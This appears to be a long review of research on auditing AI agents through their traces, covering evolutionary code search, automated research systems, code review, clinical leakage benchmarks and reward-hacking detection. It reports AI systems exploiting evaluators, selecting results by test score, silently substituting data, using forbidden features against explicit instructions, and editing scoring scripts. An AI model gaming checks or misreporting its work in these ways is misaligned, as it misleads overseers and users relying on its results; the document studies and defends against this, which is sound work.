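ShinkaEvolve lost heavily on ahc024 but was the only framework to gain on ahc027, so these results don't support ranking the frameworks by how much they overfit. Pelleriti and colleagues found that the problem predicted overfitting better than the framework did.

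They also report that two of the four frameworks overfit on at least 30% of their problems, but their own counts show three. EvoX overfit on three of eight problems, OpenEvolve on three of nine and ShinkaEvolve on two of six. Across all 30 cases, nine programs improved on both the public and private tests, nine improved on the public tests but got worse on the private ones, and the other 12 did not change on the private tests.

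The paper doesn't identify what went wrong in the ahc024 program. The program's constants may have suited the public cases too closely, or it may have crashed or run out of time on some private ones. Since EvoTrace keeps the code of every program, someone could find and examine the edit at which the private score first fell. This problem differs from leaked test data, because the search had no access to the private tests.

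An evaluator can also accept a program that doesn't do the task. In one of Oved and colleagues' tasks, programs had to schedule 300 database transactions to finish as quickly as possible. The best program from a framework called AdaEvolve scored 5.06 times as high as independent sampling, but it had scheduled only three transactions, and the evaluator never checked for the other 297. When the researchers counted only programs that scheduled all 300, the ratio fell to 1.02.

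Selection spreads this kind of fault because a program with an inflated score is likely to become a parent. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) addresses this with a second agent that reads each candidate's code and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents.

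A full record also lets researchers recover an earlier, valid result. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules for what a language model should drop from its working memory. The top-scoring program, from step 1,264, had benefited from the evaluator's failure to enforce a requirement, so the researchers reported the program from step 1,073 instead.

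### What successful searches have in common

The studies so far mostly examine where one program's score came from. Zhang and colleagues' study of optimisers compares whole searches to see why some models get further than others. They used the same selection rule with 15 models on eight tasks and ran each combination twice for 30 rounds of ten candidates, for a total of 72,000 candidates.

Models that did well without a search tended to get better final results, but the share of rounds that produced a new best score explained about twice as much of the variation in those results. Candidates that differed more from earlier ones did not, on average, lead to better results. The strongest searches gradually concentrated on one region and made frequent small improvements there.

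This partly follows from how Zhang and colleagues measured success. All the models started from the same population, so a search could finish with a high score only by setting new bests along the way. In a more direct test, they replaced some of a good refiner's candidates with candidates from a model that did about as well without a search but was worse at refining. As the share of replacements grew, results fell steadily on a route-planning task and a bin-packing task, and less consistently on a prompt-writing task. The researchers acknowledge that the two models may differ in other ways.

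Only two of the eight tasks involved evolving heuristic programs; the others involved routes, prompts or equations. The models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are also old, so the results are little help in choosing a current model.

*Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein, Kononova and colleagues, 2025) draws each program in a search as a node, linked to its parents and labelled with its score and measures of its code, such as length and depth of nesting. In the paper's runs, programs tended to get longer as the search went on. More complex programs scored better on two of three tasks, but worse on the travelling salesperson problem, where the goal is to find the shortest route through a set of cities.

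In EvoTrace, by contrast, program growth depended on the kind of task. The median best program for a mathematical task was 1.33 times as long as its seed and had 1.70 times as many numerical constants, while contest programs, which started from much larger seeds, hardly grew. A graph of code structure is therefore a poor guide to quality by itself. It also doesn't show tuning, since two programs that differ only in their constants have the same structural features, as van Stein and colleagues point out.

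### Longer runs and other tasks

All 16 EvoTrace tasks have an evaluator that automatically returns a numerical score. Most software has no such score, and an edit to a large project can affect code that the project's tests never run. EvoTrace's tuning ceilings come only from mathematics tasks and its private scores only from contest tasks, so the contest programs' private gains could also be mostly tuning, but nobody has checked.

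A hundred steps is also short for this kind of search. FunSearch, an early system of this type, needed a few million evaluations, according to van Stein and colleagues. Over a longer run, the share of repeated code might keep rising or level off, and a late change of method might produce a gain that tuning couldn't match.

Doubling the length of searches and running more of them has already changed some conclusions. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) gave each method 40 runs of 200 steps on each of five tasks. On a task about the cost of sending data between cloud servers, EvoX ranked last of three methods when judged by a single run and first when judged by the best of 40. The transaction exploit appeared in two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs, so a researcher who tried the method once or twice would probably have missed it.

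## How much more does a reviewer find with the trace than without it?

A reviewer who spots a fault in a trace might have spotted it from the finished product alone. To measure what the trace adds, reviewers have to judge the same work with and without it.

Two studies have made this comparison, both with language models as reviewers. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Ziming Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) audited research that AI systems had carried out and written up. Zijian Luo and colleagues, the team behind the cattrs case, reviewed code. In both studies, the reviewers found more with the trace, but the gain was much larger for research than for code.

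### Four faults in automated research

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Given a research task, each can plan experiments, write and run the code, and produce a paper without human help. The researchers invented a task so that it could not have been in either system's training data. In this task, a program takes a row of symbols, each with a shape and a colour, and has to determine whether the row obeys a hidden rule. For example, a rule might require exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol.

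They looked for four faults:

- inappropriate benchmark selection: testing a method on easy datasets so that it looks better
- data leakage: here, using the test data during training or tuning
- metric misuse: reporting whichever measure flatters the method
- post-hoc selection: running several experiments and reporting the one with the best test result

To test benchmark selection, the researchers had each system choose four of 20 datasets whose difficulty was disguised. Agent Laboratory picked the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 spread its choices evenly until the researchers showed it the best known score for each dataset. Then 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels.

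To test for leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A program that had learned the true rule would then score 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that it had seen the flipped labels. Five of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs scored above these limits, and three of those reported 100%. The researchers found no leakage in these runs, but the system had cut down the data it was given or made up its own. Agent Laboratory also did this in two runs, and neither of the resulting papers mentioned it.

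To test for metric misuse, the researchers offered two equally suitable measures and flipped labels so that one would come out lower. Neither system consistently chose the measure that made its results look better. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on which measure the task description listed first, and The AI Scientist v2 often reported neither.

### Choosing what to report by its test score

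Post-hoc selection was the clearest fault. Both systems run several experiments and use an internal scoring step to choose which one to develop or report. This step has access to the test results, although a held-out test set shouldn't be used for such decisions. The selected experiment's score is then partly luck, and a reader who doesn't know about the other experiments can't allow for that.

To find out whether the test results influenced the choice, the researchers took five experiments from each of 20 projects that ranked in the same order on training, validation (data used for tuning) and test scores. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A scoring step that ignored test results would still have chosen the same experiments.

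| Experiment chosen, in 200 trials each | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

With reversed scores, The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the best test result almost half the time, even though that experiment was the worst on everything else. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted less, but still clearly.

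### Auditing the paper, then the logs and code

The researchers next tested whether an auditor could detect these faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. The auditor, Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each project's task description and paper, along with rules on what to look for, and answered yes or no to whether the fault was present. It also judged the projects with the logs and generated code added.

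Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. Because half the projects had the fault, guessing would give about 50%. The F1 score measures how well the auditor finds faults, and it takes into account both the ones it misses and its false alarms:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With logs and code, the auditor's accuracy was 74%, compared with 51% from the paper alone, which is little better than guessing. With logs and code, it caught about 78 of every 100 faulty projects and wrongly flagged 30 of every 100 sound ones. Its recall, the share of faulty projects it flagged, was therefore 0.78, and its precision, the share of flagged projects that were faulty, was 78/108, or 0.72. Together these give an F1 of 0.75, compared with 0.48 from the paper alone.

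| Fault | Caught, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

When the auditor had only the paper, it flagged sound projects for leakage more often than faulty ones. Adding the logs and code doubled the share of post-hoc selection faults it caught and hardly changed the number of false alarms.

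This comparison doesn't isolate the trace, because the auditor received the logs and the code together. Accuracy rose most for leakage, which can be visible in the code that splits the data, and that code is part of the finished work. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah attribute much of the improvement to the logs and some more to the code, but their results table doesn't show either one alone.

Few leaks and misused metrics occurred naturally, so the researchers planted them by hand. To plant a leak, they changed the code and edited the logs to match, but they don't mention changing the paper. If they left the paper unchanged, nobody could have found the leak by reading it, so near-chance accuracy was inevitable. Real leaks can also be impossible to detect from a paper, but the experiment can't show how often this happens.

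The published prompt for post-hoc selection ends with a question about data leakage, a different fault, which looks like a copying error. If the auditor received the prompt in that form, the result for post-hoc selection is less reliable. The researchers report p < 10⁻⁷ for all four faults, but the benchmark-selection accuracies of 57.5% and 72.5% on 200 projects give a p-value of roughly 0.002, though a gain of that size is still unlikely to be due to chance.

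### Reviewing code with the trajectory

Zijian Luo and colleagues needed code with both a trajectory and a list of known problems. They ran three coding agents on the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, and got 339 implementations. Each task has a reference implementation that the agents never see. A language model compared each agent's code with the reference and wrote 882 comments in total on the problems it found.

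A separate agent then reviewed each implementation. It could always inspect the patch and the rest of the project, and in some conditions it also had some form of the trajectory. The reviewer was always GPT-5.6 Sol, but it ran in two scaffolds, which with three coding agents made six set-ups. The main measure was recall, the share of reference comments that the reviewer also raised.

| What the reviewer had besides the patch and project | Average recall | Estimated median cost per review, by set-up |
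|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.03% | $0.36–0.56 |
| Full trajectory | 25.87% | not reported |
| The user's and agent's messages only | 29.03% | $0.45–0.60 |
| Full trajectory, with instructions to pick out useful evidence first | 27.83% | $0.60–0.91 |
| Full trajectory, turned into a map of questions first | 30.35% | $1.13–2.06 |
| Full trajectory, read only after a first look at the code | 27.08% | $0.71–1.06 |

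The full trajectory improved recall in four of the six set-ups. In the other two, GPT-5.6 Sol was reviewing its own code, and recall fell by two comments out of 185 in one set-up and by a single comment in the other. These losses are so small that it is fairer to say the trajectory made no difference than that it did harm.

Reviewers with the full trajectory opened only about 10% of its text. On average, they found less than reviewers who had only the messages, even though the full trajectory includes those messages. The useful parts seem to have been hard to find among the command output and code that was later replaced.

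To make the map, the reviewer reads the trajectory before looking at the code and writes down what the user required. It then lists questions, typically eight. Each links an event in the trajectory to a place in the code, a case that might break that code and a test to run. The reviewer can then run up to ten such tests, and a further pass checks for problems the questions did not cover.

The map did best on average but not in every set-up. In one set-up with GPT-5.6 Sol's code, messages alone reached 21.62% and the map 18.38%. When the researchers repeated a set-up with GPT-5.5's code three times, the map and the messages tied at 36.71%, compared with 27.14% for the patch alone. The benefit of having some form of trajectory was therefore more consistent than the map's lead over messages.

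### How an agent's account leads to a bug

In the cattrs case, the reviewer knew what to test because the agent had claimed that its new path would still use registered hooks. A reviewer with only the patch could have run the same test, but would first have had to consider that the new path might skip the hooks.

The researchers' other worked example starts from a test that the agent had already fixed. FastAPI, a Python library for building web services, groups web addresses into routers, which can be nested. The task was to add automatic replies to certain requests, including OPTIONS requests, which are used to find out what an address supports. A developer can turn the replies on or off, or leave the setting unset, in which case a setting from an outer level should apply.

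While building this, the agent ran a test that failed because the wrong setting took priority. It repaired the code, and all 11 tests in its chosen set passed. The map included a question about whether the repaired rule still held when routers were nested or reused, though a reviewer might reasonably have been reassured by the passing tests.

The reviewer put one router inside another, left the setting unset on both routers, and switched it on only at the outermost level. The OPTIONS request should have succeeded but returned error 405, "Method Not Allowed". The code had saved "unset" as "off" when it copied the inner router's addresses, and at the next level that "off" took priority over the outer "on".

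### What else could explain the gain

Reviewers who saw only the patch didn't get the task description, while those with a trajectory did, because the trajectory begins with the user's request. Some of the improvement may come from knowing what the code was supposed to do. A company could give its reviewers that information without keeping the rest of the trace.

Zijian Luo and colleagues point out that 98.7% of the questions in the maps cite something in the trajectory beyond the request. So the reviewers drew on the agent's work when they wrote their questions, but the study has no condition that shows how many of the same bugs they would have found with the request alone.

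Reviews with the map used between 2.8 and 6.2 times as many input tokens as reviews of the patch alone, and a reviewer with only the patch might also find more if it used that many. This objection is much weaker for the messages-only reviews, which used about as much compute as reviews of the patch alone in several set-ups. They improved average recall by six percentage points, so extra compute probably isn't the main reason for that gain.

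Reviewers found more with the messages even though they made fewer comments. Across the six set-ups, they covered 545 reference comments with 1,890 comments when they had the messages, compared with 428 from 1,945 comments when they had only the patch.

The reference comments are another weak point, because a language model wrote them. To check the method, the researchers applied it to 100 human pull requests that developers had revised after review. By comparing the first version with the revised one, the model recovered 81% of the reviewers' 126 comments on average. But those revisions were often made in direct response to the comments. A DeepSWE reference is an independent solution, so an agent's code may differ from it because the agent chose another valid design.

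GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the DeepSWE reference comments, carried out the reviews and decided which comments matched. If it tends to overlook a certain kind of bug, that kind will be missing from both the reviews and the reference comments. This affects every condition, so it is a bigger problem for the recall figures than for the differences between them.

The gains seem to include serious bugs. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, identified 51 reference comments that explained why an implementation had failed DeepSWE's own tests. Recall on these was 22.90% with the patch alone, 30.81% with the messages and 40.40% with the map. The map raised recall on the other comments much less, from 22.79% to 29.73%. But 51 comments across three coding agents is a small sample.

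### Why the trace adds more to a paper than to a patch

The kind of fault explains part of the difference. A procedural fault may not be visible in the finished product. A paper that reports the best of five experiments can look just like one that reports the only experiment its system ran, so an auditor needs some record of the other four.

A reviewer who looks in the right place can find a bug in code without the trace. The FastAPI reviewer exposed the fault with a nested router, a test that required no knowledge of how the agent had built the feature. The trace saves a code reviewer some searching, but it can be the only evidence of post-hoc selection.

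But the two studies also withheld different things. The research auditor started with only a written account of the work and then received the logs and the code, while the code reviewer always had the code. A fairer comparison would give the research auditor the written account and the code first, and then add the logs. The gain might well be smaller, especially in detecting leakage.

The percentages aren't on the same scale either, so the auditor's increase from 51% to 74% can't be compared directly with the code reviewer's increase from 23% to 30%. An auditor that answers yes or no at random gets about 50%, whereas a code reviewer scores only by finding and describing a particular problem.

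### False alarms

In the research study, the auditor still flagged 30% of sound projects when it had the logs and code. This matters more when faults are rare. If 100 of 1,000 submitted papers had one of these faults and the auditor performed as it did in the study, it would catch about 78 and wrongly flag 270 others, so only 22% of its flags would be correct. If journals demanded logs, as the study recommends, someone would therefore also have to check each flag.

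An auditor's mistaken accusation can do harm. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes one from an AI-assisted effort to reproduce papers from ICML, a machine-learning conference. The reproduction had compared running times in different units, so the organisers had to withdraw a claim that a paper's result was wrong.

Zijian Luo and colleagues did not measure how many of their reviewers' comments were wrong, which a development team would need to know. They argue, correctly, that a comment missing from the reference list may still be valid. They also cite a study of CodeRabbit, a commercial review tool, in which developers rejected 56.3% of its comments. Some of the rejected comments were correct but out of scope or unwanted, so the figure isn't a rate of false alarms, but it suggests how much sorting a review tool can leave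 to people.

### Tests with human reviewers

People may use a trace differently from a language model that can search thousands of lines in seconds. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews with 17 developers, who relied more on spot checks and rules of thumb for oversight than on full review.

The human test closest to the two studies is in *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where 20 people judged whether an agent had completed office tasks such as screening CVs or sorting news articles. In one condition they had the usual chat view, with the prompt, a progress list and the output. In the other they also had a workflow diagram that software had built from the trace, and they could open each step to see its inputs and outputs.

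Participants reached the right verdict in 15 of 23 sessions with the workflow and 7 of 23 without it. The gain depended on whether the error showed in the diagram:

| Error | Right verdicts, chat view | Right verdicts, with workflow |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt sent two groups of articles to the wrong places | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The prompt left out a sheet for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
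| The agent added old customer reviews as well as new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent accepted a fictional place as being in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The missing book sheet appeared as a missing branch in the diagram of the steps, and some participants pointed it out. The diagram gave little help with the fictional place, which was a mistake about the content of a CV.

Participants were right most often when they compared sources, for example by checking the prompt against the output. Those who did so were right in 17 of 23 sessions, compared with 4 of 8 for those who looked at both the output and the workflow without comparing them, and 1 of 10 for those who checked only the output. More careful participants may have made more comparisons, so comparing sources may not have caused the better verdicts.

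Every case in the study contained an error, so someone who distrusted everything would have scored perfectly. Wu and colleagues therefore could not rule out that the workflow made people more suspicious without making them better judges.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) did include correct answers, but all its participants had a trace. It reports three studies, with 12 people each, of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. It guessed the youth price in six runs, and only three of the six people noticed.

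In another of these studies, participants could see the full trace beside a summary. When the agent's answer was wrong, they recognized this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65% of the time with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Many who accepted a wrong answer said the process looked reasonable. The two summaries were used with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap, but participants' explanations suggest that an orderly trace can make people trust a bad result.

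Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a display that linked such a checklist to the trace. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with it and 35 of 48 with the ordinary trace. They spotted errors faster with the new display, but they were also more confident when they wrongly accepted an answer (4.82 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.64).

None of these people were reviewing code. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) did study coding agents, and reports that people understood runs and diagnosed errors better with a visual trace than with ordinary logs. But logs are also a trace, so the study compares two ways of displaying one.

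*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) proposes a more direct test, in which developers will review AI-written changes. Some will see only the changed code. Others will also see the prompt, a short summary of the reasons for the change or the full record of the session. The researchers plan to measure defects found, false alarms, review time and whether developers accept the right changes. Comparing developers who see only the code with those who also see the prompt would show how much reviewers gain just from knowing what the user asked for.

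## Can a trace show how a model's score was obtained?

An agent that builds a predictive model usually reports a score with it, such as how well the model forecasts deaths among patients it wasn't trained on. Selective reporting is the clearest fault in the audits of automated research, but other faults can also inflate a score. The model may rely on information that won't exist yet when people use it. The agent may also have changed the script that calculates the score, or come across the answers during the run.

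### How a late column inflates a score

Suppose a hospital wants a model to estimate an arriving patient's risk of dying during the stay. The agent trains the model on the complete records of past patients, which include each patient's age and first diagnosis, but also the length of the stay, the procedures carried out and any later complications.

In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 test patients died. A model that uses only what staff knew at admission flags 50 patients, of whom 8 died. A second model also uses a column that shows whether the patient later needed a ventilator. It flags 50 patients, of whom 16 died, so it looks twice as good. But that column is empty for every new patient on the day of admission, so the second model won't perform as well in the hospital as it did in the test.

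A held-out test set doesn't expose this problem, because its records contain the same late column. Keeping test patients out of the training data guards against a model that has memorised its training cases, but the fault here is in the choice of columns. A reader who knows when the hospital fills in each column may spot the problem in the model's list of inputs. The list is less helpful if the agent has combined several columns into a feature called "risk score", because only the code that computed the feature shows what went into it.

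In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how late information, such as the length of stay, affected scores on MIMIC-IV, a research database with records of 430,731 adult admissions to a single centre. About 2% of the patients died in hospital. The late information raised AUROC (here, how reliably the model ranks patients who died above survivors) by only 0.07, but it raised AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, by 0.38. AUPRC depends more on how many of the patients at the top of the risk list died. When deaths are rare, a model can rank most survivors below the patients who died and still have mostly survivors at the top of its list.

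A developer could not detect the leak from either number, since a better model would produce the same kind of rise. A developer who looked only at AUROC might not even notice anything unusual.

### Checking when each feature became known

LeakBench gives every feature a label that depends on time:

A_j = 1 if t_j ≤ t_pred, otherwise 0

Here t_j is when feature j becomes available and t_pred is the moment of prediction. If the agent builds a new feature from several columns, the new feature is only available once all of them are:

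A_new = min(A₁, …, Aₖ)

For example, a count of a patient's illnesses that includes one complication from the third day gets min(1, 1, 0) = 0, so a model that predicts at admission can't use it. A new feature with no stated sources also counts as unavailable. In an early trial, a Claude model included a late variable in some counts, and this rule caught it.

When the checker finds a late feature, it trains the same kind of model again without that feature. The difference between the two scores is an estimate of how much the leak contributed.

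LeakBench covers five areas with six pass-or-fail checks, two for leakage and one for each of the other areas.

| Area | What a submission needs in order to pass | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | No patient in both the training and test data, and no feature from after the moment of prediction | Fatal |
| Calibration | Predicted risks that roughly match the observed death rates, and a statement that the builder checked this | Major |
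| Differences between hospitals | Results for each hospital, not only a pooled figure | Major |
| Unfamiliar cases | No individual predictions for patients with unfamiliar diagnosis codes if the model does badly on them | Minor |
| Usefulness | More benefit than treating everyone or treating no one, at every risk threshold from 2% to 10% | Minor |

Bao and colleagues don't combine the checks into a total score, because an agent could then optimise it. They drew the principles from published guidance on prediction models but chose the numerical limits themselves. Independent experts haven't yet tested whether the checks, or the labels for when each feature becomes available, match clinical judgement.

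The checker uses records of where features came from, which works better than looking for suspicious names. In one experiment, the researchers gave the late columns harmless names, such as "severity_index" for length of stay. A filter with a list of forbidden names caught the leak in all ten runs with the original names but in none after the renaming, while the checker still caught it in all ten.

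However, the checker depends on those records being accurate, and it accepted a false statement that a late feature came from early columns. When an agent writes code, LeakBench can extract a feature's sources from the code that ran, which is much stronger evidence than the agent's own description. Even then, it can miss leaks that arise during data preparation, such as when the code rescales values using the whole patient population.

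### An incomplete objective or a broken rule

LeakBench tests three kinds of builder: automatic procedures with no language model, language models that choose the features and settings, and agents that write code to explore the data before they decide. One automatic procedure, forward selection, starts with no features and repeatedly adds whichever one improves the validation score most. On an artificial data set with planted leaks, it selected every late feature in all ten runs. It did the same when the validation score was AUPRC instead of AUROC, so changing the score this way did not solve the problem.

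Forward selection picks the late columns because they predict death and nothing in its objective excludes them, without any understanding of hospitals or intention to cheat. The fault is in the objective, and an agent with the same objective may make the same choice for the same reason.

Using late features when no rule forbids them is different from using them despite an explicit rule about timing. To separate the two cases, Bao and colleagues first told agents only to maximise AUROC, then added an instruction to predict at admission and use no later information. The table shows how many runs on the artificial data used at least one late feature.

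| Builder | No instruction about timing | Explicit instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Forward selection | 10 of 10 | Not applicable |
| Four local language models, two prompts each | 8 of 8 | Not part of this test |
| DeepSeek V3, August 2026 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-4o, August 2026 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, September 2026 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
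| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The results without an instruction are consistent, apart from Claude's. Claude's transcripts show it confirming that the late features raised AUROC, then leaving them out because staff wouldn't have them at admission. Three runs through a different interface are too few to rank it against the others, but they show that an agent can work out the unstated requirement.

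The evidence of broken rules is weaker. It comes only from the two older models, and the researchers no longer have the raw trajectories of those runs. Without the trajectories, nobody can tell whether DeepSeek V3 misunderstood which columns were late, overlooked the instruction, or noticed the conflict and chose to pursue the score. The right remedy depends on which explanation is true, so the summary count of nine out of ten is of limited use.

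The September runs have full logs, and both models obeyed the instruction every time. Each model had only ten runs, so its true violation rate could still be as high as 31% (the upper end of the 95% interval). The researchers raised the number of steps from five to eight after a first DeepSeek batch in which many answers were unreadable. The readable runs from that batch had similar results, with leaks in 3 of 3 runs without the instruction and 0 of 8 with it.

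On this evidence, a clear instruction is enough for some current models on this task. The evidence doesn't show that newer models follow instructions better in general, because the interfaces and settings changed too.

### What happens when the checker names the features

In August, Bao and colleagues also tried two stronger measures. When they warned the agent that a checker would audit its submission for leakage, DeepSeek V3 still leaked in 5 of 10 runs, while GPT-4o didn't leak in any. When they ran the checker during the build and let the agent revise its submission, neither model leaked in any of its 10 runs.

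In a separate three-run test with a DeepSeek agent, the checker named the forbidden features and listed the other fixes required. The agent's average pass rate on the six checks rose from 0.50 to 1.00. Its model's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.78 because the model no longer used the late features. Evaluated without the leak, the model had an AUPRC of 0.269, about the same as the 0.261 of a model the researchers built by hand.

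The checker had told this agent what to delete, leaving it little to work out, so the researchers tried vaguer feedback with a smaller model, Qwen2.5 14B. When the checker stated the timing rule but named no features, the agent removed the late features in all three runs. When the checker only reported that the submission had failed, or only asked the agent to try again, the agent never fixed the problem. In two of the three successful runs, the agent also removed some legitimate features, which made the resulting models slightly less accurate.

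The repair may not need an agent. A short program that deleted every flagged feature and retrained the model removed the leak in all ten runs. The researchers suggest that an agent would be useful for faults that a fixed rule can't express, but they haven't tested this on current models.

### Watching the files and the scoring script

A record of which columns a model uses would not show that the agent had changed how the script calculates the score. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, looked for this with three kinds of evidence:

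- a log of each file the program opens, marked as training, validation, test or leaked data
- a fingerprint of the scoring script, which is a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file
- a trusted score, which a separate copy of the scoring script calculates from the same model

They then compared the trusted score with the score from the agent's version of the script. If the scores differed and the fingerprint had changed, they classed the run as tampering. If the scores differed but neither the fingerprint nor the file log showed anything wrong, they classed it as inconclusive. That happened in 11 of 240 control runs in which the agent changed nothing, so treating every mismatch as tampering would have led to false accusations. With the combined rule, none of the 960 control runs counted as cheating.

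The trusted score doesn't reveal every kind of cheating either. If an agent trains its model on the test data, an untouched script will also give the model a high score, so the two scores will agree. The researchers need the file log to catch that. But the log wouldn't reveal the leak in the hospital example, because the late column is in the training file, which the agent is supposed to open.

Scripted attacks confirmed that each protection covers only one kind of cheating. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on three tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging whether film reviews are positive.

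| Protection | Tampering with the score | Training on test data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Trusted scoring | 0% | 100% |
| No access to test files during training | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

The researchers then asked agents only to improve the score. In about half of these runs, the agent tried to change the scoring script or the way it reported results. Trusted scoring stopped the changes from affecting the final score but increased the median running time by roughly 25–31%. The file log recorded no attempts to use test data in training, though it can miss files that a separate process opens.

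There are reasons to be cautious about the rate of one half. Atinafu and Cohen tested only two small, old models, TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5, each in two agent set-ups. The average could be a half because one set-up nearly always edited the script and the other almost never did, in which case it would be a poor guide to what other agents do. The definition of an attempt is also broad, since it includes any edit to the scoring script, even a clumsy one. The agents were also free to edit every file in the workspace, so these runs are closer to the hospital models that had no rule about timing than to cases where a rule was broken.

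### Does the result follow the answer?

A file log can show that an agent opened something it shouldn't have, but the agent might have succeeded anyway. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, test this by changing what the agent finds. They used question-answering agents, which search for evidence and then give a short answer, and ran each question in three versions:

1. The agent has only the sources that the benchmark allows.
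2. One source also states the correct answer.
3. The same source, with the same wording, states a wrong answer of a similar type and length.

The second and third versions give the agent the same opportunity to find and use the extra statement, and differ only in the value it contains. If the agent does better in the second, that value must be the reason. One question was who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais's second film. The agent failed with the ordinary sources, gave the right name, Alain Robbe-Grillet, when a source supplied it, and repeated a wrong name when a source supplied that instead.

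Each model answered 135 questions through four different interfaces, for a total of 540 attempts in each version:

| Model | Allowed sources only | With the correct answer | With a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% |

The gap between the last two columns is 19.1 to 25.9 points, so the results depended on the supplied answer. Part of this gap arises because the agents scored lower with wrong answers than with the ordinary sources. Having the correct answer raised scores by 11.3 to 18.0 points.

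That gain also distorted the comparison between models. The larger Qwen model led the smaller one by five points with the allowed sources, but they scored about the same when both could find the correct answer.

The paper also examines whether someone could find the leak by reading the trace. For each source s that the agent saw, an automatic detector calculates

r_q(s) × r_a(s)

where r_q is the share of the question's words that appear in the source and r_a is the share of the agent's answer that appears there. It keeps the highest result. A source that repeats the question and gives the answer scores 1. This worked well when a single source contained the leaked answer, with AUROCs between 0.925 and 0.968 for telling such successes from honest ones.

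Luo and Peng then split the answer across two sources. One stated that a film was dedicated to a person with a certain code, and the other linked the code to Sam Phillips. The first source matched the question but didn't contain the answer, while the second contained the answer but hardly matched the question, so neither got a high score. The detector's AUROC fell to 0.376 for one model and 0.142 for another, so it usually rated the honest successes as more suspicious. The agents still did 11.8 and 14.6 points better with the correct answer than with the wrong one. The detector was bound to do poorly here, since Luo and Peng kept only pairs of sources that scored low on it. But an agent could piece together a leaked answer in much the same way without anyone having planned it.

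This test requires new runs with planted answers, so it can't establish what happened in a run that has already finished. It measures how much agents depend on an answer when they find one, and the researchers don't claim to show how often that happens in real benchmarks. An answer a model remembers from training would raise its score in all three versions, so the test can't isolate that effect.

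Retraining the hospital model without its late features is a similar test. In both cases, the trace or feature list shows what the builder had access to, and a second run with one thing changed shows how much the score depended on that thing.

### Many alarms and no leaks

Searching traces for suspicious words takes much less compute than running an agent again. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) used this kind of search on a benchmark in which language models build business agents, for example to review invoices or answer airline customers. Before any scored runs, they searched the files, model calls and event logs from trial runs for text that might mean the builder had seen the evaluation material.

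The search produced 348 hits across seven tasks. People read the hits in context and found no real leaks, so the raw count was not evidence of cheating. One phrase that triggered hits was "ground truth", which the agents used for test cases they had invented themselves. Reading all 348 hits at two minutes each would take nearly 12 hours.

The researchers had deliberately made the search too sensitive, which is reasonable for a first filter if someone reads what it finds. A search for fixed phrases can still miss a leak that uses other words, so finding no real leaks among the hits doesn't prove there were none. The benchmark's design gives a better reason to believe there were no leaks, because the evaluation environment starts only after the builder's environment has shut down, and the builder never has access to the files containing the test cases.

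LeakBench's checker, by comparison, made no errors on 90 labelled submissions, but these were artificial cases that its own developers prepared. Its task is also easier, because it looks up when a column became available and doesn't have to interpret an agent's wording.

The AppSci-Bench records also show how a score can be inflated without a leak or tampering. In one of the benchmark's set-ups, agents write their own tests and use them to improve what they are building. In 86 of 132 builds, the agent scored almost perfectly on its own tests, which typically contained only seven or eight cases. In 13 builds by Claude Opus 4.8 that were examined more closely, the agent's score on its own tests rose by an average of 16.9 points, but its score on the benchmark's hidden tests rose by only 3.2.

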